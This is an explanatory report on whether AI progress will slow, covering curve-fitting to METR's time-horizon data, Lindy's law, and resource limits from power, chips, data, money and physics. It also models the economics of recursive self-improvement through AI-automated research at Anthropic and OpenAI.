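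*Geometric analysis enables biological insight from complex non-identifiable models using simple surrogates* (2022) describes the ceiling of a logistic curve as non-identifiable when all the data come from the early phase, meaning that very different ceilings fit the data equally well. Data that extend into the middle of the curve make an estimate possible, but *Parameter estimation and uncertainty quantification using information geometry* (2021) finds that the range of that estimate is still extremely wide.

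In *Trying to fit a logistic curve*, Cook took 16 points from a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1, added noise, and used standard software to estimate the ceiling. When the points stopped at 12 percent of the ceiling, or even at the inflection point, the software produced no estimate. When they went up to 88 percent, its estimates ranged from 0.83 to 1.70.

The noise in this test obscured the early data because it was typically 5 percent of the ceiling, while the curve started below 1 percent. Even with 10,000 early points, one reader recovered the growth rate closely but could not locate the ceiling. *Sigmoids behaving badly* (2021) reaches a similar conclusion about forecasting in general, that S-curves often fit past data impressively but tend to forecast poorly unless the data already extend beyond the inflection point.

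### Not every S-curve is logistic

All of this assumes that growth slows as the logistic formula describes. In an epidemic, the factor (1 − y/L) represents the share of an infected person's contacts who can still catch the disease. *Why sigmoids are so hard to predict* calls this factor the damping term and points out that other processes slow differently. The post plots five curves that start at the same level and growth rate but have different damping terms. One never levels off, and the others level off at 0.5, 0.67, 1 and 2.

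The curve with a ceiling of 0.67 is the hardest to forecast. It has no damping until it reaches half its ceiling, so up to that point even perfect measurements could not distinguish it from a true exponential.

*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fitted four curves to METR's data, and all four matched the past about equally well. But their forecasts differ. AI reaches tasks that take a person a month in about September 2028 on the exponential curve, and in November 2027 on a curve with accelerating growth. On the S-curve, AI almost never reaches them.

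### Bends that came late, and bends that came

In May 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander replied to people who dismiss AI forecasts by arguing that all exponentials become sigmoids. In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, published on Astral Codex Ten, he agrees that they do, but objects that forecasters tend to place the bend at the time they are writing. The United Nations repeatedly projected that falling birth rates would start to level off, but in country after country they kept falling at the same pace. Additions of solar power kept growing even though the International Energy Agency's annual *World Energy Outlook* repeatedly showed them leveling off. Alexander puts the logistic fit to METR's data first in his list of such mistakes.

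He chose these cases because the forecasters were wrong, so they cannot show how often people predict that growth will slow earlier than it does, rather than later. The energy agency's error is also partly excusable, because its main scenarios project what would happen under policies that governments have already adopted or announced, and governments kept adding new ones.

Even a forecaster who expects a growth trend to continue can guess too low, because the trend can speed up. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, by a METR staff member, explains that at the start of 2026 the long-run trend implied a horizon of somewhat under 20 hours by the end of the year. About a month later, after the trend had sped up, the author already felt that the forecasts made at the start of the year were much too conservative.

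The airspeed record, which Alexander also discusses, supports both sides. It rose through three or four generations of technology, starting with propellers and then turbojets. Each generation improved until it reached its limits, and then a better one replaced it. Anyone who took the propeller's speed limit for the limit of all aircraft would have been badly wrong. But the record for jet aircraft rose from 976 km/h in 1945 to 3,331 km/h in 1965. At the same growth rate, it would have passed 11,000 km/h by 1985. Instead, it has stood at about 3,500 km/h since 1976. Alexander thinks this is because nobody had enough economic reason to develop the next technology.

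Processor clock speed stopped growing more abruptly. Intel's first Pentium chips ran at up to 66 megahertz in 1993, and its fastest Pentium 4 ran at 3.8 gigahertz in 2004, a doubling every two years. At that pace, desktop chips would now run at nearly 8,000 gigahertz, but the fastest reach about 6. Engineers had lowered the voltage each time they shrank the transistors, and once they could no longer do so, faster chips ran too hot. Clock speeds were still doubling every two years in 2002, so there was little sign in the trend that it was about to end.

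Total computing power kept growing because manufacturers put several processors on each chip and programmers divided the work among them. Companies now train AI on many thousands of chips at once. Forecasters who extrapolated total computing power were right, unlike those who extrapolated clock speed. AI capability could similarly keep rising after one way of improving it runs out, if developers find another.

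### Where the 22 percent comes from

Astral Codex Ten recommends Lindy's law as a default for people who know nothing about what drives a trend. Under this law, they should expect the trend to continue for about as long as it already has. Alexander illustrates this with a geyser and a sign showing the time since its last eruption. An eruption in the next hour is very unlikely if the sign reads 100,000 years, but quite likely if it reads ten minutes.

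Alexander dates the current AI boom to 2019, which made it seven years old, and calculates a 22 percent chance that it will end within two more years. The calculation assumes that the present is a random moment in the trend's life. If the trend ends within two years, it will have lasted less than nine years in total, so the present falls in the last 2/9 of its life. A random moment has a 2/9 chance, or 22 percent, of falling there. The chance that the trend lasts at least two more years is therefore 7/(7 + 2), or 78 percent, and the chance that it lasts at least seven more is 7/(7 + 7), or 50 percent.

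In this version of the law, the median remaining life is seven years. *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024), which applies the law to signs of alien technology, uses the mean instead. If the mean remaining life is seven years, the chance of surviving two more is (7/9)², and the chance that the trend ends within that time rises to 40 percent.

The answer depends even more on when the trend began.

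| Start of the trend | Age in 2026 | Chance of an end within two years (median version) | Mean version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012, when a neural network won a major image-recognition contest | 14 years | 13% | 23% |
| 2019, Alexander's date | 7 years | 22% | 40% |
| 2024, when METR's trend became steeper | 2 years | 50% | 75% |

Alexander's own explanation of the geyser supports the last row, because he counts from the last time the trend changed shape. But the 2024 change was an acceleration, and a rule for predicting when a trend will change shape does not predict whether it will then speed up or slow down.

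### Old dogs

The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott published the formula behind the 22 percent in 1993 and applied it to subjects including Broadway plays and the human species. Caves (2008), in *Predicting future duration from present age*, showed that the argument from a random moment works only when the age is unknown. For example, half of all dogs are in the first half of their lives, but a dog known to be twelve does not have an even chance of reaching 24.

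In 1999 Caves collected the ages of 24 dogs belonging to members of his university department and picked the six that were over ten. Gott's rule gave each of the six an even chance of reaching twice its age. Caves offered to bet Gott $1,000 per dog that it would not, at two-to-one odds in Gott's favour. Gott declined, and by the middle of 2008 all six dogs had died, too soon for any to have reached twice its age. Caves concluded that the rule is the best available guess only when nobody can identify any time scale, such as the lifespan of a dog, for the process.

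The rule has some value because a trend's survival is some evidence about its future. *The Lindy Effect* (Ord, 2023) shows that older things can have longer futures even if nothing becomes sturdier with age, as long as people are unsure how fragile each thing is. Suppose half of all trends have a 5 percent chance of ending in any year and the other half have a 50 percent chance. A new trend then has a 42 percent chance of ending within two years. A trend that has lasted seven years is almost certainly in the 5 percent group, and its chance of ending within the next two years is about 10 percent.

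AI is less mysterious than the geyser. Outsiders can estimate what a data centre costs, how long it takes to connect one to the grid and how much money the companies can raise, and each of these sets a time scale. Alexander agrees that understanding the process is the best way to predict it. He offers the 22 percent figure to people who reject the existing models of AI progress without supplying their own, and it is more useful as a challenge to them than as a forecast.

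### Reasons to expect a bend

Sceptics can make a good case without fitting any curve. Doubling every 4 months for ten years multiplies a quantity by about a billion. The horizon has no obvious ceiling, since a system that could do any task would have an infinite one. But chips, electricity and money are all limited, and their supply can't grow a billionfold in a decade. Their growth must eventually end, but we can't tell when from this argument.

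A better argument for an early end is that if each technology levels off, the trend continues only while new ones arrive in time to replace it. Suppose continued growth through the next decade takes three further breakthroughs, and each has an 80 percent chance of arriving before gains from the previous one run out. If those chances are independent, the probability that all three arrive on time is only 51 percent. Reasoning models appeared at about the time when, according to Ge and colleagues, gains from larger base models were levelling off, but one case is weak evidence that later breakthroughs will also arrive on time. On the other hand, AI companies are funding many lines of research at once, whereas the builders of fast aircraft had lost their customers.

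The sceptics' strongest point may be about spending. If capability doubles every time spending triples, and spending triples every year, then capability doubles every year until spending stops growing, at which point capability stops growing too. This could happen even if researchers were as productive as ever, and a chart of capability would show no slowdown beforehand. Steady growth so far is therefore no evidence that anyone can afford the spending needed to continue it.

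Researchers therefore have to study what drives AI progress to determine whether it will level off soon. Epidemiologists routinely study epidemics this way. If each infected person would infect three others in a population with no immunity, new infections start to fall once about two thirds of people are immune. Epidemiologists can calculate this threshold in the first weeks, when case growth still looks exponential, because they know how the disease spreads and how many people there are.

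*METR Time Horizons* applies this kind of reasoning to AI and predicts that the fast pace of progress since 2024 will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of spending on computation. Companies could quickly multiply their spending on reinforcement learning while it was a small part of the budget, but once it is a large part, that spending can grow little faster than the budget itself. The forecast could be wrong if developers get more out of each unit of computation, or if the budget grows faster than expected. Either change would be visible in the companies' research or accounts before METR's chart showed whether progress had slowed.

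## Which physical and resource limits could stop the growth, and when?

AI companies have raised capability largely by using more computation to train each new model, which takes chips, electricity and money. How far they can continue depends partly on how much improvement the extra computation buys. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI measured this for language models. They used a score called loss, which is high when a model predicts the next word of a text badly, and found that

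loss ∝ C^(−0.05)

where C is the number of arithmetic operations in training, counted in FLOP (one FLOP is one operation on real numbers). Ten times as much computation lowers the loss by 11 percent, whatever the starting point. Halving it takes about a million times as much.

In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind added a minimum error to the formula, because even a perfect model could not guess every next word. They also found that developers get the most from their computation when they increase the model and its training text in proportion, with about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) for each adjustable number in the model. Training on D tokens under this rule takes about 0.3 × D² operations, so ten times the text requires a hundred times the computation.

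Under these scaling laws, extra computation always helps, but each equal improvement requires multiplying the inputs by the same factor. A developer who starts with one data centre and adds another of the same size every year doubles its computation in the first year. The next doubling takes two years, and the one after that takes four. A limit on any input can therefore slow AI progress long before progress stops.

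### The view from 2024

In August 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* estimated the largest training run that each input would allow by 2030. The compute used in training runs had been growing about fourfold a year, and training GPT-4 had used around 2 × 10^25 FLOP.

| Constraint | Largest run by 2030, in FLOP |
|---|---|
| Power at a single campus | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |
| Power across several sites | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
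| Chips | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Training data | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Communication delays | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

Epoch concluded that a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP, about 10,000 times the compute used to train GPT-4, was probably feasible. It expected power to run short first and chips second.

A more recent summary from Epoch AI estimates that training compute has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. It lists xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, as the largest known training run, at 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Fivefold annual growth from there would reach 2 × 10^29 in 2029, although companies rarely publish these figures and may already have completed larger runs. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* still projects that the trends will last until 2030. It lists investor sentiment, tight regulation and shortages of chips or energy among the most credible causes of an earlier slowdown.

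### Electric power

Epoch AI found that the power needs of the leading AI supercomputers doubled every year between 2019 and 2025. In September 2026, Colossus 2, a data centre in Tennessee, could supply its computers with about 946 megawatts. If the power needs of the largest site keep doubling every year, they will reach about 15 gigawatts (946 × 2^4 megawatts) by September 2030. Cooling and other overheads would add roughly 20 to 40 percent.

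The table compares that with actual and planned supply. The data centre figures come from Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026).

| | Gigawatts |
|---|---|
| Largest AI data centre, November 2026 (New Carlisle, Indiana) | 1.0 |
| Largest planned site, due in mid-2028 (Fairwater, Wisconsin) | 2.3 |
| Yearly doubling from Colossus 2, mid-2028 | 3.0 |
| Largest American power station (Grand Coulee Dam) | 6.8 |
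| Yearly doubling from Colossus 2, September 2030 | 15 |
| Average American electricity generation, 2023 | 477 |

The record has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, but planned sites imply a doubling time of about 16 months, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Planned sites fall about a quarter short of the trend in 2028. Companies can take a large site from empty land to operation in under two years, so one could still overtake Fairwater by the end of 2028.

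A single 15-gigawatt campus in 2030 looks unlikely. It would need more power than two Grand Coulee Dams can produce, and Epoch doubted in a 2024 study that a local supply could exceed 10 gigawatts. But 15 gigawatts is only about 3 percent of what the United States generates, and the country added an average of 25 gigawatts of gas-fired capacity a year in the 2000s. The difficulty is getting the power to the right place in time. A gas or solar plant takes less than two years to build, but a new plant waits about five years for a grid connection, and a transmission line takes about ten.

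Developers are trying to avoid the wait for a grid connection. Uptime Intelligence's *Giant data centers* (2026) reports that the largest projects proposed in the first half of 2026 would generate all their own power off the grid. But proposed projects may not be built. Uptime Intelligence's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) counted more than 350 announced campuses above 100 megawatts, at very different stages of progress.

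Companies can also divide a training run among several sites, as Google reportedly did for Gemini Ultra. In a forecast reproduced on Longterm Wiki, Epoch and the Electric Power Research Institute estimate that the largest runs of 2030 will draw 4 to 16 gigawatts. Yearly doubling would put them near the top of that range. Five more doublings after 2030 would bring one AI system's needs to about 480 gigawatts, as much as the United States generates now. Limited power supply will therefore slow this trend by the mid-2030s at the latest, unless electricity generation grows at a rate no large country has achieved.

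### Chips and memory

In 2024 Epoch expected chipmakers to have two bottlenecks: packaging, which joins a processor to its memory, and high-bandwidth memory, which feeds the processor data fast enough to keep it busy. Epoch's median forecast was that one developer could devote the equivalent of 100 million Nvidia H100 chips to a training run by 2030.

That forecast looks low given how fast supply has grown. Epoch AI estimates that manufacturers had sold the equivalent of 20 million H100s by the end of 2025. The computing power of new chips has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the total stock grows at that rate, it will pass 400 million in early 2029, and a developer with a quarter of it would have the 100 million.

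Growth has slowed, though. Epoch AI estimates that it was about sixfold in 2023, and finds hints of a further slowdown since 2024 that are not statistically significant. Training runs grow fivefold a year while the stock of AI computing power grows only 2.5-fold, so they take an increasing share of it. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20 to 30 percent of the world's AI computation in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. Two doublings of that share would leave little for anyone else. Longer runs can postpone this limit, but eventually training can grow no faster than the supply of chips.

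Memory is already scarce. By the end of 2025, SK Hynix and Micron, two of the three main makers of high-bandwidth memory, had sold all they could make in 2026. Manufacturers switched production lines from ordinary memory to high-bandwidth memory, so ordinary memory became scarce and expensive too. New factories can relieve a shortage like this but take years to build, so it slows growth but doesn't end it. Chip output still jumps at times. For example, the total computing power of the Google AI chips that Broadcom shipped doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026.

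### Training data

Epoch estimated in 2024 that the public web holds about 500 trillion tokens of distinct text. The largest known training sets then had about 15 trillion. By the formula above, training a model on the whole web would take about 8 × 10^28 FLOP. If training compute grows fivefold a year from Grok 4's level, it would reach that amount in late 2028.

Developers have ways to get around this limit. Epoch thought images and video might triple the usable data. Models can also generate their own training material by making many attempts at a problem and keeping the good ones. Epoch guessed that this would roughly double the computation a training run needs, because producing the data would take about as much as training on it.

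Synthetic training data works best where a program can check the answer, so a shortage of data may slow AI's progress in governing while its progress in software continues.

### Delays inside a training run

Training also has a speed limit that extra chips don't remove. Training processes data in batches and updates the model after each one, so one batch must finish before the next can start. Within a batch, the data must pass through the model's layers in order, and the chips have to exchange results at every layer.

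If each layer of a 1,000-layer model takes 120 microseconds, which is close to Epoch's minimum for 2024 hardware, a batch takes at least 0.12 seconds, and a nine-month run has time for about 190 million batches. At 60 million tokens per batch, the model trains on about 10^16 tokens, and the run can't usefully exceed about 4 × 10^31 FLOP.

Larger batches would raise the limit, but beyond a certain size the model learns little more from them than from smaller ones. Epoch calculated that spreading the work across the United States would add about 0.11 seconds per batch, the time light takes to travel an 11,000-kilometre fibre loop, and would still allow training runs of around 6 × 10^31 FLOP.

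A later Epoch paper, summarised on Longterm Wiki, found that training runs become inefficient much earlier, above about 2 × 10^28 FLOP on the hardware of the time, because chips spend more time moving data than calculating. If training compute grew fivefold a year from Grok 4's level, it would pass that point in late 2027 and reach the paper's absolute limit, 2 × 10^31 FLOP, in the early 2030s. Chipmakers have since linked more processors closely together, which should delay both dates.

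### Money

Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, an annual rate of close to $40 billion, up from $433 million in 2023. Epoch estimates that this spending is growing about fourfold a year. At that rate, the company would be spending $640 billion a year by late 2028 and more than $2.5 trillion by late 2029, about a twelfth of the roughly $30 trillion the American economy produces each year.

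No investor will fund spending in the trillions unless AI starts earning comparable sums. Epoch's 2024 study noted that workers worldwide earn about $60 trillion a year, so spending trillions could make sense if AI could do a good part of their work. The funding limit therefore depends on capability, because each generation of models has to be good enough for investors to fund the next.

The large technology companies are close to investing more cash than their businesses generate. Epoch projected in June 2026 that the combined investment of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter. After that, they would have to borrow, sell shares or draw on savings. In August, however, Epoch judged from a study of Anthropic that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle.

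Funding can also disappear faster than any other input, since power stations and chip factories keep running once built. Axios' *AI industry's exponential faith throws a curve* lists war, a pandemic and disappointing revenue among the events that could turn investors against AI. It adds that the public might reject data centres over their power and water use.

### Ord on the cost of reasoning

In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord used OpenAI's published results to compare two ways of using more computation to improve reasoning models, which are letting the model reason for longer on each question and giving it more reinforcement learning beforehand. Ord found that 100 times more reasoning produced the same gain as 10,000 times more reinforcement learning.

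If reinforcement learning takes 0.01 percent of a training budget, a hundredfold increase brings it to 1 percent of that budget, which barely changes the total cost. A second hundredfold increase would make it cost about as much as the rest of the training, and a third would cost a hundred times the original budget. *How Well Does RL Scale?*, an essay version of the argument, estimates that an advance like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take about a million times more reinforcement learning.

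Further progress would then have to come mostly from longer reasoning, which, unlike training, costs money every time the model answers. A government that used AI to decide a million visa applications would pay for that reasoning a million times.

Ord also has an explanation for the poor returns. A model learning to predict text gets a correction at every word, but one that works on a problem for hours may learn only whether it succeeded. His *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) estimates that this cuts the information a model can learn per hour of training by a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000. This explains why reinforcement learning needs so much computation, but not why its returns should diminish so quickly. A constant reduction in efficiency, however large, raises the computation needed for every improvement but doesn't change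 the percentage increase needed for the next one.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that the data on reinforcement learning are limited and that the cost of any given capability falls fast. Epoch has measured prices falling between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level of performance. Even at the slowest rate, a task that costs $1,000 today would cost about $12 in two years. Ord can still be right about the newest capabilities, whose prices have not yet had time to fall, but this would matter little to a government that needs only last year's capabilities.

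### Better algorithms

Some of the fall in prices comes from better methods, which let developers reach the same performance with less computation. In 2024 Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that the computation language models need to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months since 2012. That rate nearly triples efficiency each year, in addition to the growth in computation.

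These gains might not continue if computation stopped growing. In 2025 Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT tested the main innovations on small models and could account for only a small part of the improvement. Most of it came from changes whose benefit grows with scale, especially the adoption of the transformer, the design behind today's language models. If training runs stopped growing, those benefits would stop growing too.

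### Limits set by physics

Companies could in principle overcome all the shortages above by building more or paying more. Physical limits are different, and they are much further away. In 1961 the IBM physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information must release at least

E = k × T × ln 2

of energy as heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At room temperature this is about 2.9 × 10^−21 joules.

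Nvidia says its Blackwell Ultra chip performs 1.5 × 10^16 four-bit operations a second on 1,400 watts. Each operation therefore uses about 9 × 10^−14 joules, enough to erase about 33 million bits at Landauer's bound, the theoretical minimum energy for erasing a bit. If an operation needs to erase 100 bits, the chip uses about 330,000 times the minimum. This minimum applies only to computers that erase information. A reversible computer, which can run its steps backwards, could in theory use less, though nobody has built a competitive one.

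Current chip technology will reach its limits much sooner. In 2023 Ho, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu estimated the maximum efficiency of CMOS, the standard transistor technology, by counting the energy used to switch transistors and charge wires and the energy lost to leakage. Their central estimate was 4.7 × 10^15 four-bit operations per joule, which they put at about 200 times the efficiency of existing processors. Blackwell Ultra's published figures suggest a factor of more than 400, so the factor depends on which chips one compares and how one counts their operations.

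Epoch AI's *AI energy use* reports that AI hardware becomes about 40 percent more efficient each year. At that rate, a 200-fold gain would take 16 years and a 400-fold gain 18, so CMOS would reach its limit around 2040. Hardware would not reach Landauer's bound until the 2060s.

### Dettmers's case against AGI

Tim Dettmers, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University known for making AI models run on cheaper hardware, thinks the useful limit is much closer. Dettmers, in *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, published in December 2025, argued that most predictions of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do everything people can, ignore the physical nature of computing. His argument has several steps:

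- A computer has to bring data together before it can use them, and the cost of moving data rises quadratically. Smaller transistors make calculation cheaper but do little for memory, so memory increasingly sets the pace.
- Graphics processors, the chips used for AI, stopped improving much in performance per dollar around 2018. Later gains came from features that work only once, such as rounding numbers from 16 bits to 8 and then 4.
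- Better ways of connecting chips in racks will also run out, by about 2027.
- Linear progress in AI takes exponentially growing resources. Once hardware no longer helps, scaling has perhaps one or two years left.

The point about rounding is right. Going from 16 bits to 4 allowed roughly four times as many operations, and going from 4 bits to 1 could at most do the same again. But hardware can also improve in other ways. Since 2024 the computing power of the largest data centre has grown about 3.3-fold a year and its electric power about 2.3-fold, so computation per watt has risen by some 40 percent a year. Epoch counts computing power at a fixed 8 bits, so coarser rounding cannot explain that gain. However, the comparison covers peak speed and not memory, and Dettmers expected gains from better racks to last only until about now.

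Dan Fu, who studies efficient computing at the University of California, San Diego, replied in the same month that large training runs used only about a fifth of their chips' theoretical speed. He added that the models of 2025 were trained on older and smaller clusters than those already under construction. Better software could recover some of the unused speed, but even full use of the chips would be only five times as fast as at present.

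Dettmers's conclusion that AGI will never happen assumes that AGI takes more computation than the remaining growth can supply, and nobody knows how much it takes. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, so general intelligence is physically possible on very little power, even if current chip designs can't match that. His argument gives good reason to expect slower progress from hardware, but much weaker reason to rule out AGI.

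### Halt or slowdown

Few of these limits would stop growth outright.

| Limit | When it could bind | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and memory | now | growth slows to the pace of new factories |
| Power | from 2028 at single sites, by the mid-2030s nationally | growth slows to the pace of new power stations |
| Web text | 2028 or 2029 | slower growth, mainly where answers are hard to check |
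| Money | about 2029 at present rates, sooner if investors lose confidence | slower growth |
| Communication delays | early 2030s | a halt to larger single runs of the present design |
| CMOS efficiency | around 2040 | a halt to gains per watt without a new technology |
| Landauer's bound | 2060s or later | a halt for computers that erase information |

The limits most likely to constrain growth within five years are therefore how fast people can build and fund new capacity. A pause in the growth of the largest data centre would not be good evidence that AI has reached those limits. In June 2026, Epoch expected no data centre to have much more computing power than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027, but it expected growth to return to the trend when larger sites open.

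Scaling laws allow a rough estimate of how a limit on spending would affect progress. Computation per training run now grows about fivefold a year, and better algorithms contribute another factor of three, for a combined 15-fold. If spending stayed flat, a dollar would still buy about 1.4 times as much computation each year because chips improve. With algorithms improving as before, the combined growth would be about fourfold. If each equal step in capability takes the same multiple of computation, progress would continue at about half its present speed. If algorithms improved only 1.5-fold a year for lack of larger training runs, that would drop to about a quarter.

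A time horizon that now doubles every 4 months would then double every 8 to 15 months. Even if it doubled every 15 months, a 40-hour horizon would grow to about five working years within a decade. These figures cover only software tasks and assume that time horizons keep following computation as they have so far. Still, a spending limit alone is not enough to conclude that AI will level off below what governing requires. That conclusion would hold only if investment collapsed or if governing depended on abilities that more computation does little to improve.

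## Will AI research done by AI speed up growth, and what do forecasters expect?

If money for new data centres ran short, AI progress would depend mainly on better algorithms, which AI systems now help to invent. Each system that makes research easier brings the next one sooner, so progress could speed up even while chips and electricity are scarce. When AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI, this is usually called recursive self-improvement. METR (2026) points out in a July note that some people use the term for any feedback from AI to AI research, while others reserve it for faster-than-exponential growth or for research without people. Some feedback clearly exists already, but its strength is disputed.

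### A model of the loop

Software efficiency measures how little computation an AI system needs to reach a given level of capability. When efficiency doubles, a company can run twice as many AI systems doing research on the same chips, and their work raises efficiency further. But the easiest improvements tend to come first, so each new one takes more work.

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, weigh these two effects with a number, r, which is how many times efficiency doubles when the total research ever done doubles. Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. It has done 100 units of research so far and does 100 a year, so the total doubles to 200 after 12 months.

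- If r is 2, efficiency has doubled twice, and the same chips now do 400 units a year. The next doubling of the total, from 200 to 400, takes 6 months.
- If r is 0.5, efficiency has risen only 1.4-fold, and the chips do 141 units a year. The next doubling takes 17 months.

| | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling of total research | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second | 17 months | 12 months | 6 months |
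| Third | 24 months | 12 months | 3 months |
| Fourth | 34 months | 12 months | 1.5 months |
| Efficiency after all four | 4 times | 16 times | 256 times |

For simplicity, efficiency in the table rises only at the end of each doubling. With r at 1, growth is exponential. With r at 0.5, progress keeps slowing but never stops, so the first doubling of efficiency takes 29 months and the second takes 58. With r at 2, infinitely many doublings would fit into two years, which is impossible, so some other limit would have to slow progress first.

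Past data do not show whether r is above or below 1. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, show that when growth is steady, r equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. The estimates they list for efficiency growth range from 1.5-fold a year for small models to 10-fold a year for the whole process of building a leading model. If research effort grew threefold a year, roughly as fast as staff and chips have grown, r would be about 0.4 using the low estimate and about 2.1 using the high one.

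### While people still do some of the work

People still do much of the research, which weakens the loop. Cunningham and colleagues therefore multiply r by two more numbers: the percentage by which research effort rises when AI capability rises by 1 percent, and the percentage by which capability rises when efficiency rises by 1 percent. If the product is above 1, progress accelerates without extra staff or chips, which they call a self-sustaining acceleration. Suppose r is 1.5 and capability rises by the same percentage as efficiency, but a 10 percent gain in capability adds only 4 percent to research effort. The product is then 0.6, and the acceleration fades.

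To estimate the real figure, they measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index. Each point on the index takes more research than the last, and they calculate that research must become at least 15 percent more productive with each point to keep the pace from falling. Reports of how much AI helps engineers imply that productivity has risen about 9 percent per point since coding agents appeared. If doubling research effort doubles the pace, each point would take about 5 percent longer than the one before, unless companies kept adding people and chips.

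Companies do keep adding them, so progress can speed up even though the loop can't sustain an acceleration on its own. Cunningham and colleagues also find that the gain per point has been rising, and they do not rule out crossing the threshold soon. The estimate depends heavily on what engineers say about their own productivity, and METR's July note calls the calibration "very loose".

An acceleration could also be brief. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half the computation, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI eliminated all the computation in that process, the total would only halve. Some improvements also have a low limit. A program that uses a chip at 50 percent of its full speed can at most become twice as fast.

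### The need for experiments

AI researchers have to train models to test their ideas for better algorithms, and that takes chips. Suppose a project takes 25 days of planning and coding and 25 days of waiting for experiments. AI that does the planning and coding ten times as fast cuts the project from 50 days to 27.5, which makes research about 1.8 times as fast. Even if planning and coding took no time, the 25 days of waiting would remain, so research could only go twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used about 90 percent of its research computation in 2024 for experiments and other work outside the final training runs.

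Defenders of the loop reply that better software also reduces the computation that experiments need. If efficiency doubles, a company can test an idea on an equally capable model with half the computation. Better researchers can also choose more informative experiments and stop failing ones early. But these gains help less with ideas that show their value only in very large models, since those experiments have to grow with the models. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an attempt to measure how well researchers' work can replace computation, but it was inconclusive.

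Eth and Davidson discuss a similar objection about training time. If training takes four months and the best methods improve every two months, each model is out of date by the time it is finished. A company could use some of its efficiency gains to shorten training instead of making the model stronger, but then each generation would improve by less.

### What the companies report about themselves

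Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its model Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1 percent in February. People still supervise the work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind these figures. In August the company had reported that AI was speeding up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2".

AI can do a large share of research work while speeding research up only modestly. If AI did 26 percent of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. AI also helps with work that it does not lead, so the true figure could be higher. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says that the private version of Anthropic's August report gave a central estimate of just below two for the overall speed-up. The company considered that estimate more likely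 too high than too low, but thought it plausible that the speed-up exceeded two.

The forecaster Benjamin Todd, whom Zvi quotes, extrapolated Anthropic's internal data on the automation of its research. On that trend, Claude would lead the research by mid-2027, and nearly full automation would be plausible by the end of that year. However, the automated share of research can't exceed 100 percent, and the remaining tasks may be the hard ones. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI agent to a robot that picks only the apples it can reach. The robot's speed on the lower branches is a poor guide to how soon it will finish the tree.

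OpenAI announced on 6 September that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern", meaning a system that, under human direction, does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks that lasted four to eight hours. Willison (2026) describes a chart from OpenAI's report in which the median researcher's daily spending on AI agents rose from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August. Spending measures how much researchers use the agents, not how much the agents achieve. A personal blog post, therandomarchivist's *2027*, reports that in November OpenAI also rated a newer model "High" for self-improvement, a level below the top of its risk scale.

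Anthropic staff give a much higher figure for their own work. Those using its best internal model reported being, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Experiments give reason to doubt such reports. In a trial in early 2025, software developers took 19 percent longer when they used AI. In a follow-up, METR (2026) estimated that developers from the original group now took 18 percent less time with AI, though the margin of error included no effect. METR thinks the true gain could be much higher, because the developers and tasks that AI helps most tended to drop out of the experiment.

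METR (2026) also surveyed technical workers on how much AI had increased the value of their work. The median answers were between 1.4 and 2 times, compared with 3 times for speed. The gain in value may be smaller because AI makes low-value tasks quick enough to be worth doing, so the extra tasks people finish add less than the original ones did.

### What METR found at Anthropic

The best outside evidence is still METR's November estimate that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before. Four researchers spent 11 weeks studying the company, using internal data and about 15 interviews. They were confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports their tentative guess that AI assistance accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration.

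The benchmark scores alone gave a speed-up of 1.9 times. Lorica notes that other ways of analysing them gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that the estimate fell to 1.4 when the analysis included other companies' models. Most of the evidence concerned tasks with clear answers. METR saw no bottleneck likely to stop further progress within a year, but its view had changed several times as more data arrived.

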